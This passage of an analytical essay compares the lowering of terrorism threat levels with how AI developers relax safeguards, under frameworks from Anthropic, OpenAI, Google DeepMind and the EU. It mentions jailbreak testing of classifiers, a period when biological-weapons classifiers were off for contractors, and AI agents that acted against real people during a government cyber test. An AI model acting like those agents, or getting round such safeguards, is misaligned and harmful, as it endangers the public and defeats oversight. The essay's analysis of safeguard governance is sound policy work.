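### An attack soon after a reduction

On 4 November 2019, JTAC lowered the UK's national level from Severe to Substantial. On 29 November, Usman Khan, a convicted terrorist released from prison the year before, killed two people at Fishmongers' Hall, next to London Bridge.

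JTAC left the level at Substantial and kept it there after another released prisoner stabbed people in Streatham, south London, in February 2020, and after a man killed three people in a park in Reading that June. It raised the level to Severe only in November 2020, after the attack in Vienna.

The political argument after Fishmongers' Hall was mostly about sentencing. Khan had served half of a 16-year sentence before his automatic release, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed the law that allowed it. Parliament ended automatic halfway release for terrorist offenders soon after the Streatham attack. At the inquests in 2021, the jury criticised how the authorities had managed Khan after his release. Examining his supervision was more useful than asking whether the national level should have stayed at Severe, because the level does not determine how probation officers supervise an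 individual offender.

Substantial means that an attack is likely, so an attack at that level doesn't contradict the forecast. If "likely" again means a better than even chance within six months, the chance of an attack within 25 days of a reduction is at least 1 − 0.5^(25/182.5), or about 9%, even if the reduction was correct. JTAC has lowered the national level to Substantial five times, and the chance of an attack within 25 days of at least one of those reductions would have been at least 38%. An agency that lowers its level from time to time should expect an attack to follow a reduction this closely at some point, and prepare its answer in advance.

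Australia had a similar experience. On 12 December 2022, two weeks after ASIO lowered the threat level to Possible, three people murdered two police officers and a civilian at Wieambilla in Queensland. Policing Insight treated the murders as a terrorist attack. ASIO kept the level at Possible for another twenty months.

The Wieambilla attack is harder to reconcile with the level. When Burgess raised the level again in August 2024, he defined Probable as a greater than 50% chance of an attack or attack planning in Australia within a year. If Possible therefore means 50% at most, the chance of an attack in the first two weeks was below 3%. But an attack that soon would also have been surprising at the higher level, since even a 75% chance over the year implies only about a 5% chance in two weeks. The attack was roughly twice as probable on the higher forecast, so it should at most have doubled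 the odds that ASIO had lowered the level too soon.

A later rise in the threat level does not prove that lowering it was a mistake. In 2022 Burgess said he could "almost guarantee" that the level would go up again. In *National Terrorism Threat Level* (Burgess, 2024), he stood by the earlier reduction and described what had changed since, including eight attacks or disruptions in four months that involved alleged or possible terrorism. His defence was stronger because he had already predicted the rise.

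An attack that happens while the level is high doesn't show that the level was right. In December 2025, sixteen months after ASIO returned to Probable, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration on Bondi Beach. In ASIO's *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026), Burgess reminded senators that Probable means an attack or attack planning is more likely than not, and warned against judging earlier decisions with hindsight. Both points are fair, but they apply equally to reductions, so an attack at Substantial doesn't show that the level was too low.

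In Northern Ireland, the New IRA exploded a car bomb outside a police station at Dunmurry in April 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Dissident republicans* (2026). The threat level was still Substantial in June. By contrast, MI5 raised it about five weeks after John Caldwell was shot in 2023. MI5 has not explained the difference, and because it never published its threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard both times.

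### Scoring many forecasts

One attack can't settle whether lowering the alert was right, so the fair test is how often attacks follow forecasts of the same kind. Suppose ten countries use the same alert levels, assign each level a probability of attack, and record whether they had at least one attack in each six-month period over twenty years, giving 400 periods in total. The results below are invented.

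| Level | Stated chance of an attack | Periods at this level | Periods with an attack | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 20% | 160 | 40 | 25% |
| Substantial | 60% | 160 | 88 | 55% |
| Severe | 85% | 80 | 60 | 75% |

The gaps at Moderate and Substantial are no more than 1.6 standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. The gap at Severe is 2.5 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that these countries use Severe too readily. They should either lower the level sooner or attach a smaller probability to Severe.

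A single country would have only 40 periods. If it spent 20 of them at Severe and had an attack in 15, the share would again be 75%, but the gap would be 1.25 standard errors, too small to show whether caution or bad luck explained it.

Reductions are even rarer. Suppose an attack had followed within six months of three of the five British reductions to Substantial. The probability of that result is 35% if the true chance of an attack each time was 60%, and 14% if it was 85%. After twenty years, the evidence would favour the reductions by a factor of only 2.5.

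A country could match the frequencies without ever changing its level. Attacks occurred in 188 of the 400 periods, or 47%, so an agency that announced a 47% chance every time would be exactly right on average but would never show when the risk was higher. The Brier score, which meteorologists devised for weather forecasts, penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none), so a lower score is better. The three levels in the example score 0.216 and the constant forecast scores 0.249, so changing the level improved the forecasts even though the forecast for Severe was too high.

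Pooling data from real countries would be harder. The British forecast of April 2026 covered six months and the Australian definition covers twelve, while Dutch level 4 means a "real chance" of an attack, with no number given. Attacks also come in waves that cross borders, so results from ten European countries in one bad year are not independent. An analyst would need to settle the definitions beforehand and then treat the standard errors above as too small.

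Foiled plots are another difficulty, because a correct warning can prevent the attack it forecasts. ASIO's definition partly solves this by counting attack planning as well as attacks. ASIO also publishes a running total of major foiled plots, which was 21 in November 2022, 24 in August 2024, 28 in February 2026 and 31 in June 2026. Outsiders can therefore attempt a check that isn't possible with the British figures.

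The total number of foiled plots rose by three during the twenty months at Possible, or about 1.8 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one foiled plot in a year is 83%, well above the threshold for Probable, which casts some doubt on the 2022 reduction. But ASIO may have used a different definition in 2022, and may not have counted plots the same way on each date. Three is also a small number, and even if the true chance had been 50% a year, there would have been about a one in nine chance of three or more foiled plots in twenty months.

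### Writing the announcement

An agency preparing to lower its level could start from something like this, for an imaginary country:

> We have lowered the threat level from Severe to Substantial. We now put the chance of an attack in the next six months at between 50% and 75%, which is lower than at Severe. We raised the level last March because the number of active plots had doubled. That number has returned to its earlier range and stayed there for two reviews. An attack is still likely, so guards at schools and places of worship will stay until a separate review in May. We ask you to keep any measure that takes more than a week to restore. We will raise the level again if the number of plots doubles, or sooner if we learn of a specific plan. By September we will publish an account of the threat over the past year.

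The first paragraph links the reduction to the reason for the earlier increase, as ASIO and the Swedish Security Service did. The probability range matters because commentators will otherwise supply their own. The Strategist's *Lowering of Australia’s terrorism threat level a success*, a commentary that praised Burgess for "informed courage", described Possible as still meaning a 50–50 chance of an attack. Under the definition Burgess gave two years later, 50% is the upper limit for that level.

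A range also shows when a level has become too broad. In June 2026 Burgess complained that Probable "does not tell the full story", because political violence was becoming more likely than the word suggested. ASIO could not move to the next level, Expected, without intelligence about a specific attack. Rintoul reports in *Tony Burke says country’s terror threat level system under review* that the home affairs minister then confirmed a review of the system. With published ranges, ASIO could have announced a rise from 55% to 80% without changing the level, and could later announce a fall the same way.

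The second paragraph separates the forecast from the measures and sets a review date for the guards. Officials will need its opening sentence if an attack comes within weeks, and that sentence is much more convincing in the original announcement than in a statement issued after the attack.

The condition for raising the level again also protects the agency. If the number of plots doubles six months later and the agency raises the level, it is following its plan rather than admitting an error. The Swedish Security Service did part of this in January 2026, when it published a new decision to keep the level at 3. *The elevated terrorist threat level remains due to the serious security situation* (2026) warned that events abroad could quickly affect the threat and that the Service expected the security situation to keep deteriorating. It did not specify how much deterioration would return the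 level to 4.

None of the five reductions came with a promise of a full debrief, although the Dutch assessments contain much of the material for one. A debrief should give the dates on which the threat rose, peaked and fell, as the agency now understands them. It should also give the date of the last serious evidence of danger, so that readers can calculate how long the level stayed up afterwards. Finally, the debrief should report how many plots the police stopped, which indicators proved misleading, and which protective measures staff found useful or pointless.

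Agencies can usually disclose more at this stage than during the alert, because some trials will have ended and some plotters will know what the police found. Where secrecy still applies, the agency can write a full classified account and a shorter public one. After the Bondi attack, ASIO had an outside reviewer examine its earlier investigation of one of the alleged gunmen. It kept the report classified, published only the main conclusion, and promised the full text to the royal commission investigating the attack. An agency could do the same when an alert ends quietly, giving the full account to an oversight committee while the decision-makers still remember their reasons.

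## What AI developers' rules say about relaxing safeguards

AI developers have a commercial reason to relax their safeguards, so their rules have to guard against relaxing them too easily as well as too late. Their published frameworks contain detailed criteria for strengthening safeguards but much less about removing them. Most recorded reductions have come through edits to the frameworks themselves.

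### The precaution of May 2025

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. On 22 May 2025 it applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. The deployment half of ASL-3 covers misuse, mainly through classifiers, AI models that check requests and answers and block those that could help someone make a weapon. The security half protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers.

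Anthropic raised Opus 4's safeguards to ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed a model to stay at ASL-2 only if Anthropic showed that it was far enough below the relevant capability threshold. Otherwise Anthropic had to act as though the model had passed it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had this ability. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same day under ASL-2.

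To rule out the danger, Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways an attacker would use the model and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources couldn't draw out those skills, even from a version without safety training, and forecast how much the test results might improve before the next round.

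When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. This was close to a stand-down criterion, since the evidence that would have kept the model at ASL-2 could also return it there. But Anthropic set no date for deciding. Version 2.2 required the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but this review only had to confirm that they were suitable and working, not that the model still needed them. Anthropic replaced that version before the first year was up.

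The evidence needed to undo the precaution has become harder to collect. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its explanation of the policy's third version that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It therefore can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, although passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. An old model can also become more capable as people find better ways to prompt and fine-tune it.

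Version 2.2 also kept a model from dropping below the threshold just because similar help had become available elsewhere. It compared what an attacker could do using the model with what the attacker could have done using the online resources of 2023. If free models elsewhere began to offer the same help, Anthropic's model would add less danger in practice, but its result against the 2023 baseline would not change. Anthropic chose the fixed baseline for a sensible reason, which was to measure how much risk the current generations of AI models were creating.

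### What became of the levels in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and stopped tying each capability threshold to an AI Safety Level (ASL) that Anthropic had defined or promised to define. Anthropic still uses the term ASL for the safeguards it maintains on existing models. For future capabilities, the policy describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, but doesn't list the safeguards that would support it. The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone.

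Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and one company might be unable to meet the higher levels by itself. For example, the research organisation RAND judged in a report that the strictest of its five security levels for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

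The table shows the change by comparing version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The thresholds do not match exactly, so each row pairs the nearest equivalents.

| Ability | What version 2.2 required | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
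| More advanced weapons work | ASL-4, expected but not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Automating an entry-level Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | No separate threshold, but regular reports on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
| Dramatically faster AI progress | At least ASL-4 security | Security research, logs of AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports |

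ASL-4 security would have protected the weights against theft by states. In version 3.4, Anthropic still recommends roughly that standard to the industry but no longer promises to reach it before training or deploying a model with those abilities. The ASL-3 protections in the first row stayed firm, while the requirements for more dangerous models became weaker before any model had officially triggered them. Anthropic removed no safeguard already in force, so this was not strictly a relaxation, but it had a similar effect on what the public could expect from the company later.

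Version 2.2 already contained a narrower exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's added contribution to the danger would be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. But Anthropic rewrote the policy without waiting for such a case, arguing that a careful developer might pause while others went ahead, leaving those with the weakest protections to set the pace. Version 3.4 concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

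The footnote would have required Anthropic to point to a real rival, but the rewrite relies on a forecast about rivals in general. One advantage of acting early is that the company could publish its reasons calmly instead of changing the rule during a launch.

In his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Version 2.2 had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy as a living document. Version 2.2 allowed the board to amend the policy, so the rewrite followed the rules. That doesn't answer the objection, since people who relied on the commitment expected it to hold even when it became hard to keep. Parliament did much the same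 with the five-year limit in its 1984 terrorism law, passing a new Act without one.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the new version requires Anthropic to publish its reasoning about overall risk. This lets the company signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Such a signal would be useful to a regulator, though giving a warning burdens the company much less than stopping would.

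### Anthropic's current rule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains two standards for changing a safeguard. It was still the current version when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

The stricter rule applies to the ASL-3 protections. Specifics may change, but Anthropic "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". Anthropic can therefore swap one measure for another, but the rule gives no condition for going below today's level of protection. Even if every company that sells synthetic DNA began to screen its orders reliably, so that a would-be attacker had much less use for a model's advice, Anthropic could not respond with lighter classifiers unless it first changed the policy.

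The looser standard applies to any safeguard that Anthropic describes in a Risk Report, the assessment it publishes every three to six months. The company will either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Temporary changes are exempt, and the policy sets no limit on how long they can last.

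Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already create. The board must also approve changes to the policy. No clause specifically requires approval to weaken a single safeguard, although the officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, which might include weakening one.

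The public might not learn for about seven months that Anthropic had weakened a safeguard. A Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can come six months after publication, so a change made just after that date could go unreported until then. The policy requires earlier updates when certain new models appear, but not when a safeguard changes.

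### The threshold Anthropic reported meeting in November 2026

The Financial Times reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market debut that the company had activated part of its policy, according to an AI-written Swedish summary, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That part is almost certainly the threshold for automated research and development. In a filing to the US securities regulator on 10 November, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the filing with two earlier versions. The second had warned only that Anthropic might imminently meet the threshold.

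The threshold is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. In the second case, the trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means making two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, then a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

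Anthropic based its determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, the company said it believed, though with uncertainty, that this particular model had not met the threshold.

The outside evaluator METR had already agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but it thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

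Meeting the threshold calls for the measures in the last row of the table above. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own staff and models. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to a specific incident. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

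Version 3.4 has no procedure for withdrawing such a determination. If the expected acceleration never happens, Anthropic could decide it was wrong to declare the threshold met, or keep the measures because they are useful anyway. Outsiders would struggle to judge either decision, because Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the material it didn't allow METR to publish.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

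The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the most explicit conditions for lowering safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them.

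The last of those conditions slows a race to the bottom but doesn't fully prevent one. Suppose two companies each promise to stay slightly more protective than their least protective rival. If a third company releases a model with almost no safeguards, both can weaken their own safeguards to just above that level and still keep their promises. The condition about overall risk should stop them, but it depends on OpenAI's own estimate.

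The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links safeguards to "critical capability levels", its term for capability thresholds. Before the general release of a model that reaches one, an internal governance body must accept a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable. The company can revise the case and the safeguards afterwards, but the framework gives no condition for removing a safeguard. The February 2025 version warned that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

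The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves the choice of safeguards largely to each company that signs it. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead only if their models meet them. A company that changes its framework must record what it changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the change. It must also update its report on a model if it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds.

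| Framework | When a safeguard may come down | Who decides | Who learns of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | When a replacement is at least as robust, for ASL-3 | Chief executive and scaling officer; the board for policy changes | The public, usually in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, after advice | The public |
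| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No stated condition | Internal governance bodies | No set announcement |
| EU code, July 2025 | When risks stay acceptable under the company's own criteria | The company | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |

The European code requires the fastest reporting, but only for changes to the written framework. A company could weaken a classifier without changing the framework, and the AI Office would then have to rely on the rule about updating the model's report.

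### Six ways a safeguard can come down

The frameworks and their histories contain six ways to relax safeguards. Some weaken a safeguard already in force, while others weaken a requirement that would have strengthened it.

| Route | Written rule | Documented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer rules a capability out | The evidence that keeps a model at ASL-2 under Anthropic's version 2.2 | No known removal of ASL-3 |
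| A better safeguard replaces an old one | Anthropic's "equally or more robust" standard | New classifiers, January 2026 |
| The developer redefines a threshold or a safeguard's scope | Approval by Anthropic's board | Insiders left out of ASL-3 security, May 2025 |
| A rival releases a model without safeguards | Anthropic's former footnote and OpenAI's framework | No known use |
| Trusted users get an exemption | Vetting and other controls | Exemptions from the ASL-3 classifiers |
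| The developer tunes a filter to cut false positives | Only the general rules on changes | Claude Fable 5, from June 2026 |

Ruling out a capability has let developers avoid adding safeguards, but it has not visibly led them to relax existing ones. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, so it didn't have to write the safety argument required at that threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, its rewritten policy dropped the threshold.

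Replacing a safeguard is the least controversial route, if someone compares the new one with the old. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a second generation of Anthropic's classifiers. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and the researchers tested it with more than 1,700 hours of attempts to jailbreak it, or get around the model's safeguards with prompts.

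Anthropic has since built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the outside testers it had paid to attack its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal of at least matching those testers as completed on 6 October. The system gives Anthropic a repeatable way to check a new classifier against an old one, but it also means the company is testing its own safeguards.

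Of the ways developers have relaxed safeguards, redefinition has the longest history. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped two promises from the ASL-2 security standard then in force. One was to protect models against distillation (training another model on their outputs), and the other covered attacks carried out at scale. Its reason was that ASL-2 models had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. OpenAI made a comparable change of scope in April 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and left that risk to its other policies.

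Anthropic changed its security standard's treatment of insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state. Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to stop theft by the employees best placed to commit it.

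Anthropic argued that the weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, more probably through a jailbreak than theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly affect the risk. This argument is reasonable, but one stolen copy posted online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The timing makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic narrowed the standard because of the evidence or because it was about to have to meet it. Anthropic did publish the change and its reasons on the day it took effect, which is more than MI5 has done for either of its reductions in Northern Ireland.

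A threshold can also move when its baseline changes. Version 2.2 defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at about 1,000-fold. In version 3.4, progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If that fastest rate were 50-fold a year, the threshold would rise to 2,500-fold, which is two years of progress at that rate.

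Anthropic narrowed the same threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the date covered by its August report. Under the new wording, steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later.

Exempting trusted users from safeguards need not reduce safety. A laboratory that develops vaccines, for example, may need answers that a classifier would block. Version 2.2 required criteria for choosing such users and other controls giving equivalent assurance, such as vetting, secure access and monitoring. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Version 3.4 confirms that some users are exempt from the classifiers but does not specify how many or when their exemptions end. If the list of exempt users grew slowly, it could weaken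 a safeguard considerably without any change to the official level.

### Tuning a filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It then tuned the safeguards to catch fewer harmless requests by mistake. Version 2.2 had already listed switching to a less capable model in a particular field as one possible temporary safeguard.

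Tuning may or may not be a relaxation. Suppose a filter receives a million harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones each week.

| | Harmless requests caught | Dangerous requests missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original filter | 10,000 | 5 |
| Same filter, less sensitive | 2,000 | 10 |
| Better filter | 2,000 | 5 |

Either change spares 8,000 users a week, but making the original filter less sensitive also doubles the number of dangerous requests that get through. The difference is large for a persistent attacker. Someone who tries 20 versions of a request has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the original filter, and an 88% chance with the less sensitive one. (This assumes that each attempt is independent and that nobody closes the account.)

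A developer that reports only a fall in false positives leaves out whether the filter now misses more harmful requests. Making the filter less sensitive may still be right, since students and doctors are worse off when a model refuses a harmless question, but the developer should then describe the change as a relaxation rather than a repair.

### A gap that nobody approved

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a lapse in which the classifiers that guard against biological weapons were off for contractors' traffic for months. No rule authorised this, and it fits none of the six routes.

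Each of the six routes begins with a decision, so someone can be asked to explain it, and there is a date to count from. This lapse had no approver and no review date. Anthropic could have exempted contractors legitimately by vetting them and monitoring their use. Because it never made that decision, nobody was assigned to check whether other controls made up for the missing classifiers.

Anthropic's official safeguard level also stayed at ASL-3 while part of the traffic lacked one of the main ASL-3 safeguards. When commanders at American bases added measures beyond Bravo, the bases had more protection than their official level indicated. In both cases the level was a poor guide to the protection in force. An outsider who tested Anthropic for a ratchet using only the dates of its announced levels would find one rise and no reductions.

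Version 3.4 requires each Risk Report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report, including temporary departures. Without this rule, the public would probably not have heard of the lapse. But a report that comes out every three to six months can only describe a lapse like this afterwards.

A simple technical check would find a missing classifier much sooner. The developer can test every channel that reaches the model, including those for staff and contractors, by sending a harmless request that the classifiers should always block and alerting an engineer if an answer comes back. Daily tests should reveal a missing classifier within about a day. The check depends on a complete list of channels, because a channel missing from the list would go untested until someone remembered it.

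## Writing conditions for relaxing an AI safety level

An AI developer that relaxes a safeguard immediately saves money and keeps users the safeguard would have driven away, while other people would bear most of the harm from a mistake. An official who lowers a terrorism threat level gains nothing comparable and risks being blamed for the next attack. Conditions for relaxing an AI safety level therefore have to withstand pressure to relax it too soon, which is rarely the problem with terrorism alerts.

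Anthropic acknowledges this pressure. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Even so, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

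A model can also become more dangerous after its release, even if its weights stay the same, because people find better ways to use it. If a model answers a difficult laboratory question correctly one time in ten, a user who asks 20 times and can recognise a correct answer has an 88% chance of getting one. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind. Test results go out of date as people's methods improve, and the policy Anthropic adopted that month called for a full new assessment after six months of such improvements.

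Time without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a relaxation is safe. Suppose an unfiltered model would cause a catastrophe once in 50 years on average if it is dangerous, and once in 500 years if it isn't. By the earlier formula, a year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by e^(−0.018), or 0.98. Ten such years would leave the odds at 84% of their starting value.

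Safeguards can also be too strict and last too long. A filter that blocks a vaccine researcher does some harm every day, and a safety team that expects blame for removing it has the same motives to keep it as the officials who kept threat levels high. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy welcomed the unwinding of old requirements that had seemed to distort the company's safety work. That person wanted the change, but the post still points to a risk that developers will rewrite a rule if it makes relaxation practically impossible.

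### Which state should expire

As argued earlier, a high terrorism alert should expire because officials are reluctant to lower it. AI developers have the opposite incentive, so the relaxation of a safeguard should expire unless they renew it.

In a hypothetical example, a filter costs a developer $2 million a month in computing and lost business, and it prevents half of the disasters that would each cause $1 billion of damage. By the earlier cost rule, the filter is worth keeping if the monthly chance of a disaster without it is above 2/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4%. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own threshold is 4%. When the chance is between 0.4% and 4%, the developer gains by removing the filter, even though keeping it would be better for society.

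| Monthly risk without the filter | If the strict state expires | If the relaxed state expires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, so the filter should be on | The filter lapses. Society loses a net $3 million a month and the developer gains $1.5 million | The filter returns, as it should |
| 0.1%, so the filter should be off | The filter lapses, as it should | The filter returns unless the developer renews the relaxation. Society loses $1.5 million a month and the developer loses $1.95 million |

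Each default is wrong in one of the two cases. If the strict state expires when it should have continued, the developer profits from the mistake and has no reason to correct it. If the relaxed state expires when it should have continued, the developer loses nearly $2 million a month and has a strong reason to collect the evidence for a renewal. The second mistake, which is also the cheaper one, should therefore be corrected sooner.

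The argument depends on the developer wanting to renew the relaxation. If cautious managers make the decision and nobody tells them about the filter's drawbacks, they may let a sound relaxation lapse. A strict safeguard therefore needs a regular review of whether anyone still needs it, although it should stay in force if the review is inconclusive. The developer should bring figures on wrongly refused requests to that review, since the people refused won't be taking part.

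### What could justify a relaxation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has set itself an exit rule. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute had made the changes and could resume most of its testing.

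The public could tell in advance what would end AISI's pause. However, all three conditions were tasks for AISI to complete, and completing a task doesn't prove that it worked. A better exit rule would also require a result, such as a trial in which agents tried to reach real systems and failed. Anthropic's current pause needs both tasks and results as conditions. Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run by at least six weeks, which prevents an early restart but doesn't show when a restart would be safe.

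Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a different kind of exit condition, which depends partly on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation also ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end Anthropic's obligation to delay even if its own model remained just as dangerous. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* makes a similar criticism of the company's older footnote about rivals without safeguards, calling it "worrisome".

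A relaxation should instead depend on evidence about the danger, and the most direct evidence is a new capability test. Testers need strong elicitation, using the best available prompts, tools and extra training to draw out what the model can do. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, reproducible results and safety margins. For relaxation, the margin provides hysteresis and also matters because a model that scores just below the threshold today may exceed it with next month's tools.

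Capability tests are most useful for small or old models. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from other evidence that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit through testing alone. If a test is too easy to reveal a model's limits, a developer can't use it to show that the model is weak enough to relax a safeguard.

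A developer can also relax one safeguard by replacing it with another that works as well. It has to show that the replacement is no worse, which takes more evidence than finding no difference in a test. Suppose testers send 300 dangerous requests to each of two filters, and each misses 5%. Given the margin of error, the new filter's true miss rate could still be nearly three percentage points higher than the old one's.

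Finally, defences outside the company may have improved, for example because suppliers of synthetic DNA have started screening orders. But if 38 of 40 suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can still buy from the other two, so a 95% screening rate may give far less than 95% protection. The developer should, with the authorities' agreement, send test orders to the suppliers most likely to accept them rather than rely on the overall screening rate.

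Whether a safety level can be relaxed depends partly on the baseline against which risk is measured. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that a fixed baseline could hold a careful developer back while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that measuring against whatever dangers already exist could allow gradual "risk creep". If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk that existed before it, the total risk rises to about 2.6 times its original level, even though each step looks modest. A relaxation rule can avoid this by counting improved defences while ignoring rivals' weaker safeguards, and by keeping the original baseline in every assessment.

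### What 3,000 clean trials prove

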